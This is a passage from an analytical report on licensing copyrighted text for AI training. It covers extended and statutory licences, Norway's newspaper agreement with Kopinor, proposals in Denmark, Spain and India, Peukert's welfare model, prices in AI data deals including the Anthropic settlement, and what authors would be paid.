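Stim, by contrast, requires licensees to use independent software that links each generated song to the works that influenced it. The software currently comes from a company called Sureel, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. Tracing influence is much easier for a small music model with a known list of licensed songs than for a language model trained on most of the public web. Resemblance is also easier to detect than influence. A generated song may sound like a famous ballad that had little influence on the model, while its harmony comes from thousands of songs it does not resemble.

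A collective licence can work with a rough division of fees, so Sag's objection does not show that such licences are impossible, only that they would be poor at rewarding the writing that helps models most. A flat payment per title pays a pamphlet as much as an encyclopaedia and encourages people to register as many titles as possible, which is easy now that a model can write a book in minutes. A payment per word encourages padding. Societies would need rules about what counts as a work and a way to keep machine-written books out of the repertoire.

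Peukert cites research by the economist Ruth Towse, who concluded that publishers and other intermediaries get most of the benefit of copyright and that all but a few star artists receive relatively little. A voluntary scheme that pays €4.50 a title will not change that, and it gives small rightsholders little reason to join.

In March 2026, the European Parliament called for voluntary agreements sector by sector. Three months earlier, Peukert's study for its legal affairs committee had instead recommended a statutory licence, partly because voluntary deals would leave coverage patchy and favour large rightsholders. Sector-by-sector agreements suit books, journals, news and music, where licensing societies already exist or are forming, but forum posts and product reviews have no such organisation. The Internet Licensing Collective comes closest, because a website can attach its terms for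 crawlers to see, but a forum's operator would be licensing posts that belong to its users.

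## Extended and statutory licences

Most of the rightsholders missing from voluntary schemes never refused. In the image data almost 98% expressed no choice, and most of the Cambridge authors who had not opted in probably just hadn't replied. The law can bring silent rightsholders into a scheme in two ways. An extended collective licence covers them on the same terms as the society's members unless they opt out, and a statutory licence covers everyone, including people who object. The sceptics' fourth premise is that such schemes could reach much more text but weaken the consent that licensing was meant to secure. Extended licences would add less text than the sceptics assume.

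### How an extended licence works

Before the 1960s, public broadcasters in the Nordic countries played music under agreements with national collecting societies, but no society represented every composer. Finding the non-members and negotiating with each would have cost too much. The broadcasters played their music anyway, and the societies promised to cover any claims. Axhamn (2025) explains in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* that this was still infringement and exposed the broadcasters to criminal penalties.

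The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence. Rightsholders' organisations and the committee drafting the law rejected it as too great an intrusion on authors' exclusive rights. Both accepted a compromise in which a society and a broadcaster would negotiate freely, and the law would extend their agreement to similar works by authors outside the society. Those authors gained the right to be paid and to opt out. The Nordic countries wrote this arrangement into their copyright acts in the early 1960s, largely to legalise what the broadcasters were already doing.

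Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive sets conditions for extended licences. They are available only where getting permission from each rightsholder is "typically onerous and impractical". The collecting society must represent a sufficient share of the rightsholders in that type of work. It must treat non-members equally, publicise the scheme before anyone uses their works, and let them withdraw those works easily at any time. In the Nordic countries, a ministry or government agency usually decides whether a society qualifies.

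Publicity matters because a non-member who has never heard of the scheme cannot opt out. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a seminar presentation on the Swedish system, lists poor information for rightsholders among the system's practical weaknesses.

An extended licence can expand a majority into near-total coverage, but a collecting society must first sign up that majority. In the image data, extending a licence to everyone who had not opted out would raise coverage from 0.07% to 98%. But a society that represented only 0.07% of rightsholders would fail the test of representing enough of them, so its licence could not be extended. A society with Cambridge's response, where more than half of authors agreed, might pass. Extended licences therefore suit books, journals and newspapers, which have established societies, but do little for forum posts and hobby blogs, which have none.

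The earlier estimates put digitised professional writing at 5.4 trillion tokens, with 3.6 trillion in distinct books, 0.8 trillion in journal articles and 1 trillion in news. This includes books whose owners nobody can trace, which an extended licence can cover. If opt-outs removed 5% of the text, 5.1 trillion tokens would remain, compared with 2.9 trillion under voluntary licences. Adding the 3.2 trillion tokens of open text gives 8.3 trillion, a little under half of what a frontier run needs and enough to support about a fifth of the computation in the 10^26 example without repeating text. The true figure is lower because some old books are counted in both the professional and open text.

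### Norway's newspaper agreement

Norway has come closest to an extended licence for pretraining. In late 2023, Norwegian rightsholders' organisations complained to the government about the use of their works in language models. The government asked the National Library to test whether protected text improved Norwegian models and to suggest how to pay for it. In the tests, newspapers and books together improved the models.

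On 19 December 2025, the library signed the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* with Kopinor, Norway's collecting society for text and images. Kopinor signed for 23 organisations of writers, publishers, journalists, composers and artists. The agreement covers only newspaper text. It excludes pictures, magazines and the trade press, as well as any articles that publishers withhold.

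The National Library of Norway describes a rolling limit under which it can train only on newspapers that are at least a year old when it publishes a model. The limit has been tighter in practice. Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, reported in November that the library could so far train only on articles published up to the end of 2024. The delay protects publishers' sales of their newest articles, which are worth the most to them, and withholds little of the text the library needs to teach a model Norwegian.

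The state pays NOK 45 million (roughly €4 million) a year, adjusted for inflation. Neither side can end the agreement before January 2028 unless the other seriously breaches it or the main assumptions behind it change. Publishers keep half the money, and journalists share the other half whether or not they belong to a union. Each newspaper divides its journalists' share equally among those who write. Greger reports that staff at *Aftenposten*, one of the largest papers, can expect around NOK 2,000 to 4,000 each, while some at small local papers will receive up to NOK 10,000 because fewer people share the money. The head of the journalists' union said that paying by individual contribution would require dedicated staff and take millions from the fund.

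The agreement becomes an extended licence, covering writers whom Kopinor does not represent, only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative for this use. It is unclear whether the office has done so. Without its approval, the agreement is an ordinary voluntary collective licence with unusually broad membership. According to Kopinor, one of its existing extended licences allows the library to give people in Norway online access to digitised books published up to 2005.

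If a court finds that the extended licensing rules do not apply to the training, Kopinor and the library will split the cost of outsiders' claims equally. Kopinor must cover other claims from Norwegian or foreign rightsholders over use the library has paid for, much as the music societies once protected the broadcasters.

Rightsholders can withdraw their works from future training at any time. Every three months they update a list of articles to delete, and the library must then remove those articles from its corpus. If so many rightsholders leave that the remaining text no longer represents Norwegian writing, the library may end or renegotiate the agreement. Models it has already released stay in circulation.

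### Who may use the Norwegian text

The agreement gives the newspaper text only to the National Library, which may let Norwegian universities train research models on it. Anyone else must make a separate deal with the rightsholders, and the library will then help deliver the files. The agreement therefore adds nothing to a frontier developer's corpus.

Companies and public bodies can use the finished models free of charge, even commercially. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) explains the two main restrictions. Users may not deliberately try to extract the training text, and they may not run a service whose main purpose is to replace reading the newspapers. The same conditions apply to models that others build from the library's models.

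Norway has not trained a model on permitted text alone either. The National Library of Norway (2026) built its Borealis models on Gemma 3, an open model that Google had already trained on a far larger corpus. The agreement explicitly does not cover how others trained any model the library builds on. In the first release, in May 2026, the licensed newspapers supplied only about 10,000 fine-tuning exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs.

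The preview of the next generation, *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview* from the library's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, uses more data. It starts from Google's Gemma 4 and continues pretraining on a mixture that includes licensed material. The model-hosting company Featherless describes a related model in *nb-gpt-gemma4-26b-a4b-instruct-aurora-2604-pre* (2026), which puts that extra pretraining at about 90 billion tokens. The licensed newspapers can be only a small part of that total.

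### How many tokens an agreement like Norway's yields

The tests that preceded the agreement give a good idea of how much text it covers, though the text tested may differ somewhat from the text covered. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) counted 9.0 billion words of protected newspaper text after cleaning and removing duplicates. That is 12 billion tokens at three quarters of a word per token, but the true figure may be nearer 18 billion because tokenizers often split Norwegian words into more pieces than English ones.

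The newspapers supply a lot of text for Norway. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports training a family of Norwegian and Scandinavian models on 25 billion to 88 billion tokens each. A frontier training run needs 18 trillion tokens, or 1,500 times what the newspapers supply.

Adding books would roughly triple the total. De la Rosa and colleagues counted 18.1 billion words of protected books, and 26.1 billion words of books and newspapers together. But a licence that depends on public funds can stall even when both sides agree. Kopinor and the library have finished negotiating a book agreement, but the government's 2027 budget includes no money for it, according to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026). The budget does include the second year of newspaper payments. Kopinor's director wrote the article with the heads of a publishers' and a writers'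 association, all of whom want the book deal, but the lack of funding is a matter of fact, not opinion.

Norway also offers a way to check how much text extended licences could supply worldwide. Its protected books and newspapers contain 22.4 billion words, or about 30 billion tokens, excluding translations, which other countries hold in the original language. That is 5,300 tokens for each of its 5.6 million people. If every high-income country licensed as much per person, these countries, with 1.4 billion people, would supply about 7.5 trillion tokens. Adding today's open text would bring the total to 10.7 trillion, three fifths of the tokens used in a frontier run.

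This figure is higher than the 5.1 trillion tokens estimated above, mainly because the National Library has digitised almost all Norwegian books and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Few other countries have done the same. The figure is probably too high for large countries, since speakers of small languages tend to publish more titles per person. It also assumes that every rich country passes an extended licensing law, including the United States, which has none.

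In *The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses*, Bergstrøm of the National Library of Norway attributes the Nordic successes to public money, representative societies, willing legislators and a culture that accepts collective management of rights. Bergstrøm warns that these conditions may take time to build elsewhere.

### Denmark and Spain

On 8 December 2025, Denmark's Ministry of Culture approved the country's first extended licence for AI, which allows the collecting society Tekst & Node to license literary works for use in AI tools (Foged 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The licence covers teaching in primary schools, administration in educational institutions, and internal work in companies and other organisations. A teacher could paste a short story into a chatbot, for example, but a developer could not train a general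 model on it, so the licence supplies no pretraining text.

In 2023, Danish rightsholders proposed an extended licence specifically for AI, covering text and data mining outside the EU exceptions. According to Foged (2024), in *Extended collective licensing for text and data mining (AI)*, the ministry decided instead that Denmark's general extended licence could fill the gaps, and proposed adding a right to mediation because large technology companies were hard to bring into negotiations.

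In November 2024, Spain's government published a draft decree that would have let collecting societies grant extended licences for developing general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Authors' organisations objected strongly, and the government withdrew the draft two months later, as Wolters Kluwer recounts. No EU country yet has a working extended licence for training general-purpose models.

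Norway's newspaper publishers negotiated with a public library that promised them a delay, a ban on competing services and no transfer of their text. In Spain, authors faced the prospect of collecting societies licensing their work to commercial AI companies. That difference may explain much of the opposition in Spain, though writers' trust in their societies also differs between the two countries. If so, an extended licence is hardest to introduce for the developers who need the most text.

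### The limits on a national licence

An extended licence is valid only in the country whose law creates it. A Danish licence can cover a Norwegian novelist's book when someone copies it in Denmark, but it does not authorise copying the book in Germany. A developer that collects text in one country and trains in another could need separate licences for the same works. The only general remedy is for the EU to create a single scheme or require its members to recognise each other's licences.

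The EU's text and data mining exception is a bigger obstacle, because national law cannot override it. An extended licence is therefore useful only for works whose owners have already reserved their rights under the exception, and those owners can opt out of the licence too.

Extended licences are useful because they cover the majority of rightsholders, who take no action. If a copyright exception covers training, developers can already use that majority's lawfully accessible work without paying. Suppose a country has 1,000 novelists and 30 reserve their rights. The exception lets a developer use the other 970 novelists' books. Of the 30, perhaps 10 also opt out of the extended licence, so the licence adds 20 novelists to the developer's supply. Without the exception, the same licence would cover around 990.

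The 20 novelists still gain something. Foged points out that an owner who fails to opt out of the exception gets nothing and sets no conditions, while one who fails to opt out of the extended licence gets a share of the fee under fixed terms. Many Danish rightsholders have reserved their rights, including the national broadcaster and a large newspaper group, and some will have done so to be paid rather than to prevent the use of their work.

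Denmark's government asked the Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence how to repair the system. The group recommended improving opt-outs across the EU and, if they still did not work by the end of 2026, changing Article 4 to require explicit consent. That change would make extended licences far more useful, because a rightsholder's failure to opt out would no longer let developers use the work for free. The Danish Media Association, which represents news publishers, wanted an opt-in rule immediately.

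However well an opt-in rule is designed, collecting societies cannot license works to AI developers who refuse to negotiate. Danish law does not require AI companies to join negotiations or take part in mediation. When the Council of the EU surveyed governments, most of those that replied said that collecting societies rarely license training because developers are unwilling to negotiate, according to Lexis+.

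The expert group therefore suggested trying final-offer arbitration for the press. If talks failed, each side would submit its terms and an independent body would choose one set unchanged. An extreme offer would probably lose, so both sides would have a reason to be moderate. This would make licensing harder to avoid, although a developer could still train on other text.

A licence to copy works for training may also not cover a model's outputs, such as a recited news article. *Licensing works for AI* treats it as clear that a developer needs permission to include protected works in a model's output, whatever the exceptions say about training. Wolters Kluwer notes that widening the licence to cover outputs could interfere too much with authors' rights. Norway has a rule against deliberate extraction, which reduces the risk of recitation but does not help when a model repeats an article unprompted.

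Removing works after training is another difficulty. Spain's draft would have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out, but it did not explain how this applied to models already on sale. Taken literally, it could have required retraining every two weeks. Norway's rule is weaker, since an opt-out affects only later training, but developers can comply with it.

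### Statutory licences and India's proposal

Under a statutory licence, the law grants permission and an official body sets or collects the fee, so the licence needs no representative society and no agreement from developers or authors. The Nordic broadcasters asked for essentially this and failed to get it. Axhamn describes proposals by legal scholars to remove the opt-out from the EU exception and pay rightsholders instead, as some European countries do for private copying by charging a levy.

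India has one of the most detailed proposals. A committee formed in April 2025 by the government department responsible for copyright rejected both a free exception and voluntary licensing. IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) summarises the committee's December 2025 proposal. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rightsholders could not opt out. Once a developer earned money from the model, it would pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide revenue to a new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. The collective would pay creators, including those who belong to no collecting society. Developers would also have to disclose their datasets.

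The committee published these ideas in the first part of a working paper. The proposal had no legal force, and a mandatory licence of this kind would need a change in India's copyright law.

A statutory licence would make enough text available, because the indexed web contains far more usable text than a frontier training run needs and developers would no longer have to find and persuade owners. Text behind paywalls and in unscanned books would still be hard to get, since a right to copy a work does not include a right to be given a copy. Under India's "lawfully accessed" condition, a newspaper could still put its articles behind a paywall, but a blogger could not do so without losing readers.

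A statutory licence for AI training may conflict with international law. Copyright treaties allow exceptions only if they pass the three-step test: they must be limited to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and not unreasonably harm authors' legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer concludes that a statutory licence for AI training would either risk failing this test or be so narrow that it gave developers little legal certainty. Permission to train any model on every kind of work is hard to describe as a special case, and it would end the market for training licences that publishers have begun to build. Defenders could reply that fair payment reduces the harm to authors, but payment would not help meet the special-case requirement.

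### Peukert's welfare model

Peukert makes the economic argument for a statutory licence in a study for the European Parliament. His model compares rules by how much text or other material they leave available, since more material makes an AI system more valuable to its users. It combines a formula for how many rightsholders opt in at each royalty with a formula for value that raises the share of available works to the power of 2.88.

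Applying these formulas to each rule shows why he prefers a statutory licence to voluntary deals. The last column repeats the calculation with an exponent of 0.3, an arbitrary figure for a model that loses quality slowly as its corpus shrinks.

| Rule | Share of works available | Value compared with full access, Peukert's exponent | Value with an exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, no payment | 0.07% | Almost nothing | 11% |
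| Opt-in, royalty of 1.8% of revenue | 50% | 14% | 81% |
| Opt-in, royalty of 2.5% of revenue | 94% | 85% | 98% |
| Opt-out | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Statutory licence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rules rank the same in both columns because value in the formula rises with access and depends on nothing else. The size of the gaps depends on the exponent. With Peukert's exponent, a scheme that half of rightsholders joined would eliminate most of the value of AI, but with an exponent of 0.3 it would eliminate less than a fifth. Peukert derived his exponent from images, so there is little reason to trust it for text.

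The opt-in shares are even less certain, because only the share at zero payment is based on what rightsholders actually did. He also assumes that the share of works available matches the share of rightsholders who agree, but a few large owners often control much of the best material. The opt-out row has the same problem. If the 2% who opted out held 20% of the works, the value under his exponent would fall to 53%.

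Under the value formula, a free exception without an opt-out also gets the same score as a statutory licence, since both make every work available. Any reason to pay authors must therefore come from outside the formula. If AI systems take readers and income from writers, fewer people may write, leaving later models less new text to learn from. A royalty could offset some of that loss. The formula also leaves out anything an author loses by being unable to refuse, because it measures only the value of an AI system.

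### Losing the power to refuse

Some authors do not want their work in a training corpus at any price. A novelist might object because a model could imitate her style, or because she dislikes what the developer does with its products. A statutory licence pays her but does not let her refuse. In the British survey, most authors welcomed a collective licence, but most also wanted to keep an opt-out. Many writers therefore seem to see payment and the right to refuse as separate matters.

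The right to refuse also has practical value for authors who want to sell. A rightsholder who can say no can hold out for a higher fee, limit the licence to three years or forbid verbatim output, as HarperCollins did. Once the law has granted permission, the author depends on an official to set the price and conditions. Large publishers would probably lose the most, because they have the most bargaining power today. A blogger whose pages developers already take for free would give up a right she could hardly use, and might receive a small payment.

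Copyright law has removed the right to refuse before. Since 1909, American law has let musicians record their own version of a song after its first release, without the songwriter's consent, in return for a set fee. Few people consider this outrageous. But the songwriter still decides whether to release the song, and the licence covers one well-defined use. A licence for AI training would apply to millions of writers who have already published their work on the web, and the resulting models could do almost anything, including compete with them.

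The strongest reason to keep a right of refusal is that it may reduce the value of AI very little. Even with Peukert's steep exponent, losing 2% of works lowers that value by only 6%. A legislature could make payment compulsory and still allow opt-outs, which would resemble an extended licence without the requirement for a representative society. This would bring in almost as much text as a full statutory licence as long as few people opted out. It would still treat silence as permission, so it would not meet the consent standard used here.

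## What licensed text would cost

The sceptics' fifth premise is that a frontier corpus would cost too much even if every rightsholder were willing to sell. Nobody has bought one, so estimates have to start from much smaller deals, whose prices per token differ by a factor of more than 400.

### Prices in disclosed deals

Most AI licences are confidential, but *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists 24 major deals collected from announcements, company filings and press reports. The largest text licence on the list is News Corp's with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's models. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, and OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million. Academic publishers have earned less.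 Wiley reported $23 million from several AI companies, and Taylor & Francis received about $10 million from Microsoft.

More recent prices fall in the same range. *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, and that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

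The table converts some of these prices into dollars per trillion tokens, assuming 130,000 tokens per book. The Reddit row is the roughest because it relies on a guess of 40 tokens per post or comment. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit told investors that its users had written over a billion posts and 16 billion comments, which comes to about 0.7 trillion tokens.

| Payment | Reported price | Text covered | Price per trillion tokens |
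|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book for three years | 130,000 tokens a book | $38 billion |
| Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 a book, once | 130,000 tokens a book | $23 billion |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | About 8 billion tokens, if Amazon gets the whole archive | $2.5–3.1 billion a year |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | About 0.7 trillion tokens | $0.09 billion a year |

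Norway's newspaper payment, at roughly $0.4 billion per trillion tokens a year, falls between the last two rows.

The prices vary so much partly because the buyers are paying for different things. The Amazon deal allows training on *Times* articles and also lets Alexa summarise them. If Amazon were paying only for each year's new articles, about 47 million tokens at Sag's rate, the price would be $480 billion per trillion tokens. Nobody would pay that for pretraining text, so much of the fee must be for fresh news that Alexa can use immediately. Some newer arrangements drop the flat fee. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Microsoft has planned a marketplace that pays publishers when AI products use their content. Such payments are a poor guide to the value of an old archive as training text.

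HarperCollins's $5,000 is closer to a pure training price, but it applied to selected nonfiction titles. A developer will pay most for the books it wants most, so the average price for millions of ordinary books would probably be lower.

### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known price for a book comes from the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*. After Judge Alsup's split ruling, Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

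The settlement covers 482,460 books, and rightsholders claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that each claimed book would receive $3,127 after about $122 million in legal fees and other costs. The author and publisher normally split this equally if the publishing contract is still in force. The official settlement website lists the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November. Anthropic's IPO that month made the last $450 million of the settlement due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

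This sum is not the price of a licence, because rightsholders gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later conduct and over anything Claude writes, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) says Anthropic used the pirated copies to train Claude, but according to the Authors Guild, Anthropic has said that neither pirate library was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially.

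The $3,000 a book reflects the law on damages. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 a book for wilful infringement, and both sides had reason to avoid a trial. The settlement also left out most of the pirated material. The libraries held about seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, and paying $3,000 for each would have cost $21 billion.

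The claim rate is more useful for judging how many rightsholders would join a licence. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of eligible people usually claim in a class action. In this case, letters and emails reached rightsholders for 99.5% of the books, and a claim was worth thousands of dollars per book. This supports the idea that personal contact and money together can get most rightsholders to respond.

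But a book counted as claimed if only one claimant filed for it, and publishers could file for thousands of titles at once. Bloomsbury alone has 14,087 titles on the list. Claimants were also accepting money for past copying, which is easier to agree to than future training. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued Anthropic separately.

### One trillion tokens at three prices

One trillion tokens is about 7.7 million books of 130,000 tokens each. At $3,000 a book, they would cost about $23 billion. The table repeats the calculation at $300 and $30 a book. The last two columns use the earlier estimates of how much professional writing voluntary and extended licences could supply, with articles and news priced at the same rate per token as books.

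| Price per book | 1 trillion tokens | 2.9 trillion (voluntary licences) | 5.1 trillion (extended licences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $23 billion | $67 billion | $118 billion |
| $300 | $2.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $12 billion |
| $30 | $0.23 billion | $0.67 billion | $1.2 billion |

The computation for a single training run costs much less than most of these totals. An NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips do the same work for less. Even at $30 a book, a trillion tokens would cost more than the computation.

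The final training run, however, is only a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Experiments, salaries and the computers that serve customers cost far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, largely in data centres, and planned to spend more in 2026. A trillion tokens would cost about $23 billion at $3,000 a book. That is about 6% of the four companies' 2025 investments, and at $300 a book the share would be about 0.6%. The burden is heavier for a company without its own cloud business. The $23 billion would use up more than a quarter of the proceeds from Anthropic's $81.3 billion flotation.

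A complete corpus would also include web text, which is much cheaper if Reddit's deal is any guide. Suppose a developer combined the 3.2 trillion tokens of free open text with 5.1 trillion tokens of professional writing and 9.7 trillion tokens of web text at Reddit's rate. The web text would cost about $0.9 billion a year. The whole corpus would cost about $13 billion with books at $300 each, or about $2 billion with books at $30. Whether the fifth premise is true therefore depends mostly on the price of a book, since any frontier developer could pay $30 a book but hardly anyone could pay $3,000.

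Two factors would push the price down. A developer can do without any particular novel, so publishers would have to compete unless they sold through one collecting society. Unlike a chip, the same text can also serve many developers at once. If ten developers each paid $300 for a book, its rightsholders would receive $3,000.

As long as Judge Alsup's fair use ruling stands, a developer in the United States can buy a printed book and scan it, as Anthropic did, instead of licensing it. That costs roughly $30, or much less second-hand, so a licence would have to offer clean files or more legal certainty to be worth hundreds of dollars. A law requiring consent would remove this option and let rightsholders hold out for more, so the prices developers pay today may underestimate what they would pay under such a law.

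### What it would cost to write the text again

Kandpal and Raffel estimate what a developer would pay people to write a corpus of the same size from scratch. They assume that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about 0.2 cents a word, or $1.6 billion per trillion tokens. At that rate, Llama 3's corpus would cost about $24 billion.

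The researchers kept these assumptions deliberately low. At the same rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition, excluding printing. The researchers applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with estimated spending on training hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. The text would also have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten organisations compared, and more than all of it for three.

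The comparison is good evidence that language models depend on an enormous amount of unpaid work, but weak evidence of what a licence should cost. The text already exists, so its owners do not need to recover the cost of writing it from AI developers alone, and many have already earned money from readers. Some actual licences pay more than the estimate and others pay less. A 100,000-word book would cost $214 to write at Kandpal and Raffel's wage, but HarperCollins's buyer offered $5,000. Reddit's posts would cost about $1.1 billion to retype, which equals 18 years of Google's payments.

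Replacement cost does set a ceiling on the price of licensed text, because a developer would rather commission new text than pay more for existing text of equal quality. Developers already commission some text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training material, had reached about $450 million in annualised revenue by 2025. That is four times what News Corp and Reddit together receive each year from OpenAI and Google. However, developers use most of this expert material in the later stages of training, not in pretraining.

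Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers owe writers compensation, but they acknowledge the opposing view that a developer owes nothing for what its model learns, just as a software engineer who learns a programming language from a blog post and is promoted as a result doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. The wage calculation cannot settle this dispute, because it depends on how long the post took to write, which is the same whether an engineer or a model learns from it.

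### What a typical author would receive

The same sums look very different to authors. Suppose that AI developers paid $1 billion a year into a fund, and that a collecting society kept a tenth and divided the rest by length, which doesn't require tracing how a model used each work. Three companies with annual revenue of $20 billion each could raise about $1 billion by paying 1.8% of it, the royalty at which half of rightsholders would join according to Peukert's formula.

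If the fund covered only the 7.7 million books in the trillion-token example, each would earn $117 a year, or $58 for the author after an equal split with the publisher. Across all 5.1 trillion tokens of professional writing, the author's share would fall to less than $12 a book. If the fund covered a full frontier corpus of 18 trillion tokens, the author would receive about $3 a book and a blogger 13 cents for a 2,000-word post.

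A typical novelist with two books in print would therefore earn about $23 a year from the middle version, too little to care about. At the same annual rate per book, Bloomsbury would earn about $160,000 from its titles on the settlement's list. Bloomsbury's half of the settlement itself comes to about $21 million at the estimated $3,000 a title, and many authors resented seeing publishers collect so much when their own books had earned back their advances.

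Authors often receive nothing from today's licensing deals. Of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, only seven pay the people who made the material. The rest pay publishers, platforms or other intermediaries. *Le Monde* is an exception. Its journalists are entitled to a quarter of its AI licensing revenue, which the researchers credit to union pressure.

Writers also want more than money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that writers can build a reputation as experts only if readers know who wrote the work. A payment of $12 a year would not replace citations for an academic who wants them.

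### Could paying creators increase displacement?

Paying creators could speed up their replacement by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a platform that sells creators' work alongside an AI system trained on it. Its main example is Shutterstock, where customers can buy a photograph or generate one.

A simple example using their equations shows the mechanism. There are 100 customers spaced evenly along a line according to taste, with a weaker photographer at one end and a stronger one at the other. A customer whose taste matches the weaker photographer's exactly would pay $40 for her picture, and each step away from her reduces that by $1. The same rule applies to the stronger photographer, starting at $80. The AI, trained on both photographers' work, matches everyone's taste and makes pictures worth $70 to each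 customer, and the platform charges $70 for them. The platform sets a single price for both photographers' pictures and gives them half of that revenue. The weaker photographer needs $150 to cover her costs.

If the platform pays nothing for training, it keeps the whole $70 from every AI picture, so it wants to make the photographers' pictures expensive. But if it charged more than $30, the weaker photographer could not cover her costs. She would leave and take her pictures, which would make the AI worse. At $30, she sells 10 pictures, the stronger photographer sells 50, and 40 customers use the AI.

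Now suppose the platform has to share half its AI revenue equally between the photographers. The weaker photographer can live on that income, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of a photograph to $75. She sells nothing, her rival sells five, and 95 customers use the AI, which is no better or cheaper than before.

The weaker photographer's income rises from $150 to about $1,660 and the stronger one's from $750 to about $1,850. The platform earns slightly less. Customers do worst, because many had been buying $30 pictures that were worth far more to them. Luo and colleagues find more generally that paying creators raises their incomes and the total benefit to everyone combined, but lowers the benefit to consumers. As the AI improves, the paid creators lose even more of their sales but earn more from training.

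The result assumes that the AI depends on the creators' work enough for the platform to fear losing it, that a creator who leaves can withdraw her data, and that customers find the AI easy to direct. Luo and colleagues show that some demand for human work returns when writing prompts takes enough effort. The result also depends on the revenue-sharing rule. If creators are paid according to how much their data improves the AI, those who contribute little may earn too little to stay.

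Language models fit these assumptions poorly. OpenAI does not sell novels, so it cannot raise their price to push readers towards ChatGPT. A novelist who stops publishing also does not remove her existing books from a corpus. The payments are much smaller than in the model, where the weaker photographer receives a quarter of all AI revenue. An author who gets $12 a year for a book could not afford to keep writing if readers stopped buying it. The model is more relevant to companies that both sell creative work and generate substitutes for it, such as stock photography sites. For text, it mainly shows that a licence fee can compensate writers for lost sales without preventing them.

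### Large developers and large publishers

A fee that Google can easily afford may keep a start-up out of the market. Voluntary licences for 2.9 trillion tokens at $300 a book would cost $6.7 billion, nearly 50 times the estimated computing cost of a 10^26 run, making text the main expense of entering the market. Kandpal and Raffel worry that even at the very low wages they assume in their own proposal, only the richest companies could pay in advance, so they suggest royalties that fall due once a model earns money.

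In an essay for the competition-policy site ProMarket, Peukert argues that licensing concentrates both sides of the market, and he expects fewer AI companies to end up buying from fewer publishers. Finding, negotiating and auditing contracts takes specialist staff, and a large developer can spread their cost over far more revenue than a small one can. Some contracts are also exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that News Corp's contract with OpenAI is, and add that payment in credits ties a publisher to the developer's products. Among rightsholders, only the largest publishers and platforms can negotiate directly. Independent journalists and small forums have no one to bargain for them, although their writing may be just as useful.

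Peukert proposes a statutory or collective licence on standard terms, open to every qualified developer. A public body would review the fee periodically, larger developers would pay more, and both small and large rightsholders would be paid. He discloses that two German collecting societies represent him as a rightsholder and that Google has supported some of his research.

Standard terms would remove most of the negotiating costs and prevent exclusive deals. They can be offered without a statutory licence, which would take away rightsholders' right to refuse. EU law already requires collecting societies to license on objective and non-discriminatory criteria, so a voluntary scheme could publish one tariff for everyone. Large publishers could still withhold their best titles and license them separately, and only a compulsory scheme would prevent that.

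Whether the fee is a flat sum or a share of revenue matters as much as whether every developer is offered the same terms. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would owe $900,000 under a 1.8% royalty, but a flat fee of $1 billion would bankrupt it. However, a royalty is hard to apply to a company that gives its model away, as Meta did with Llama 3, or that builds one into a search engine and earns its money from advertising. If the tariff counted only direct sales of AI services, some of the richest developers would pay the least.

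## Repeating licensed text and adding generated text

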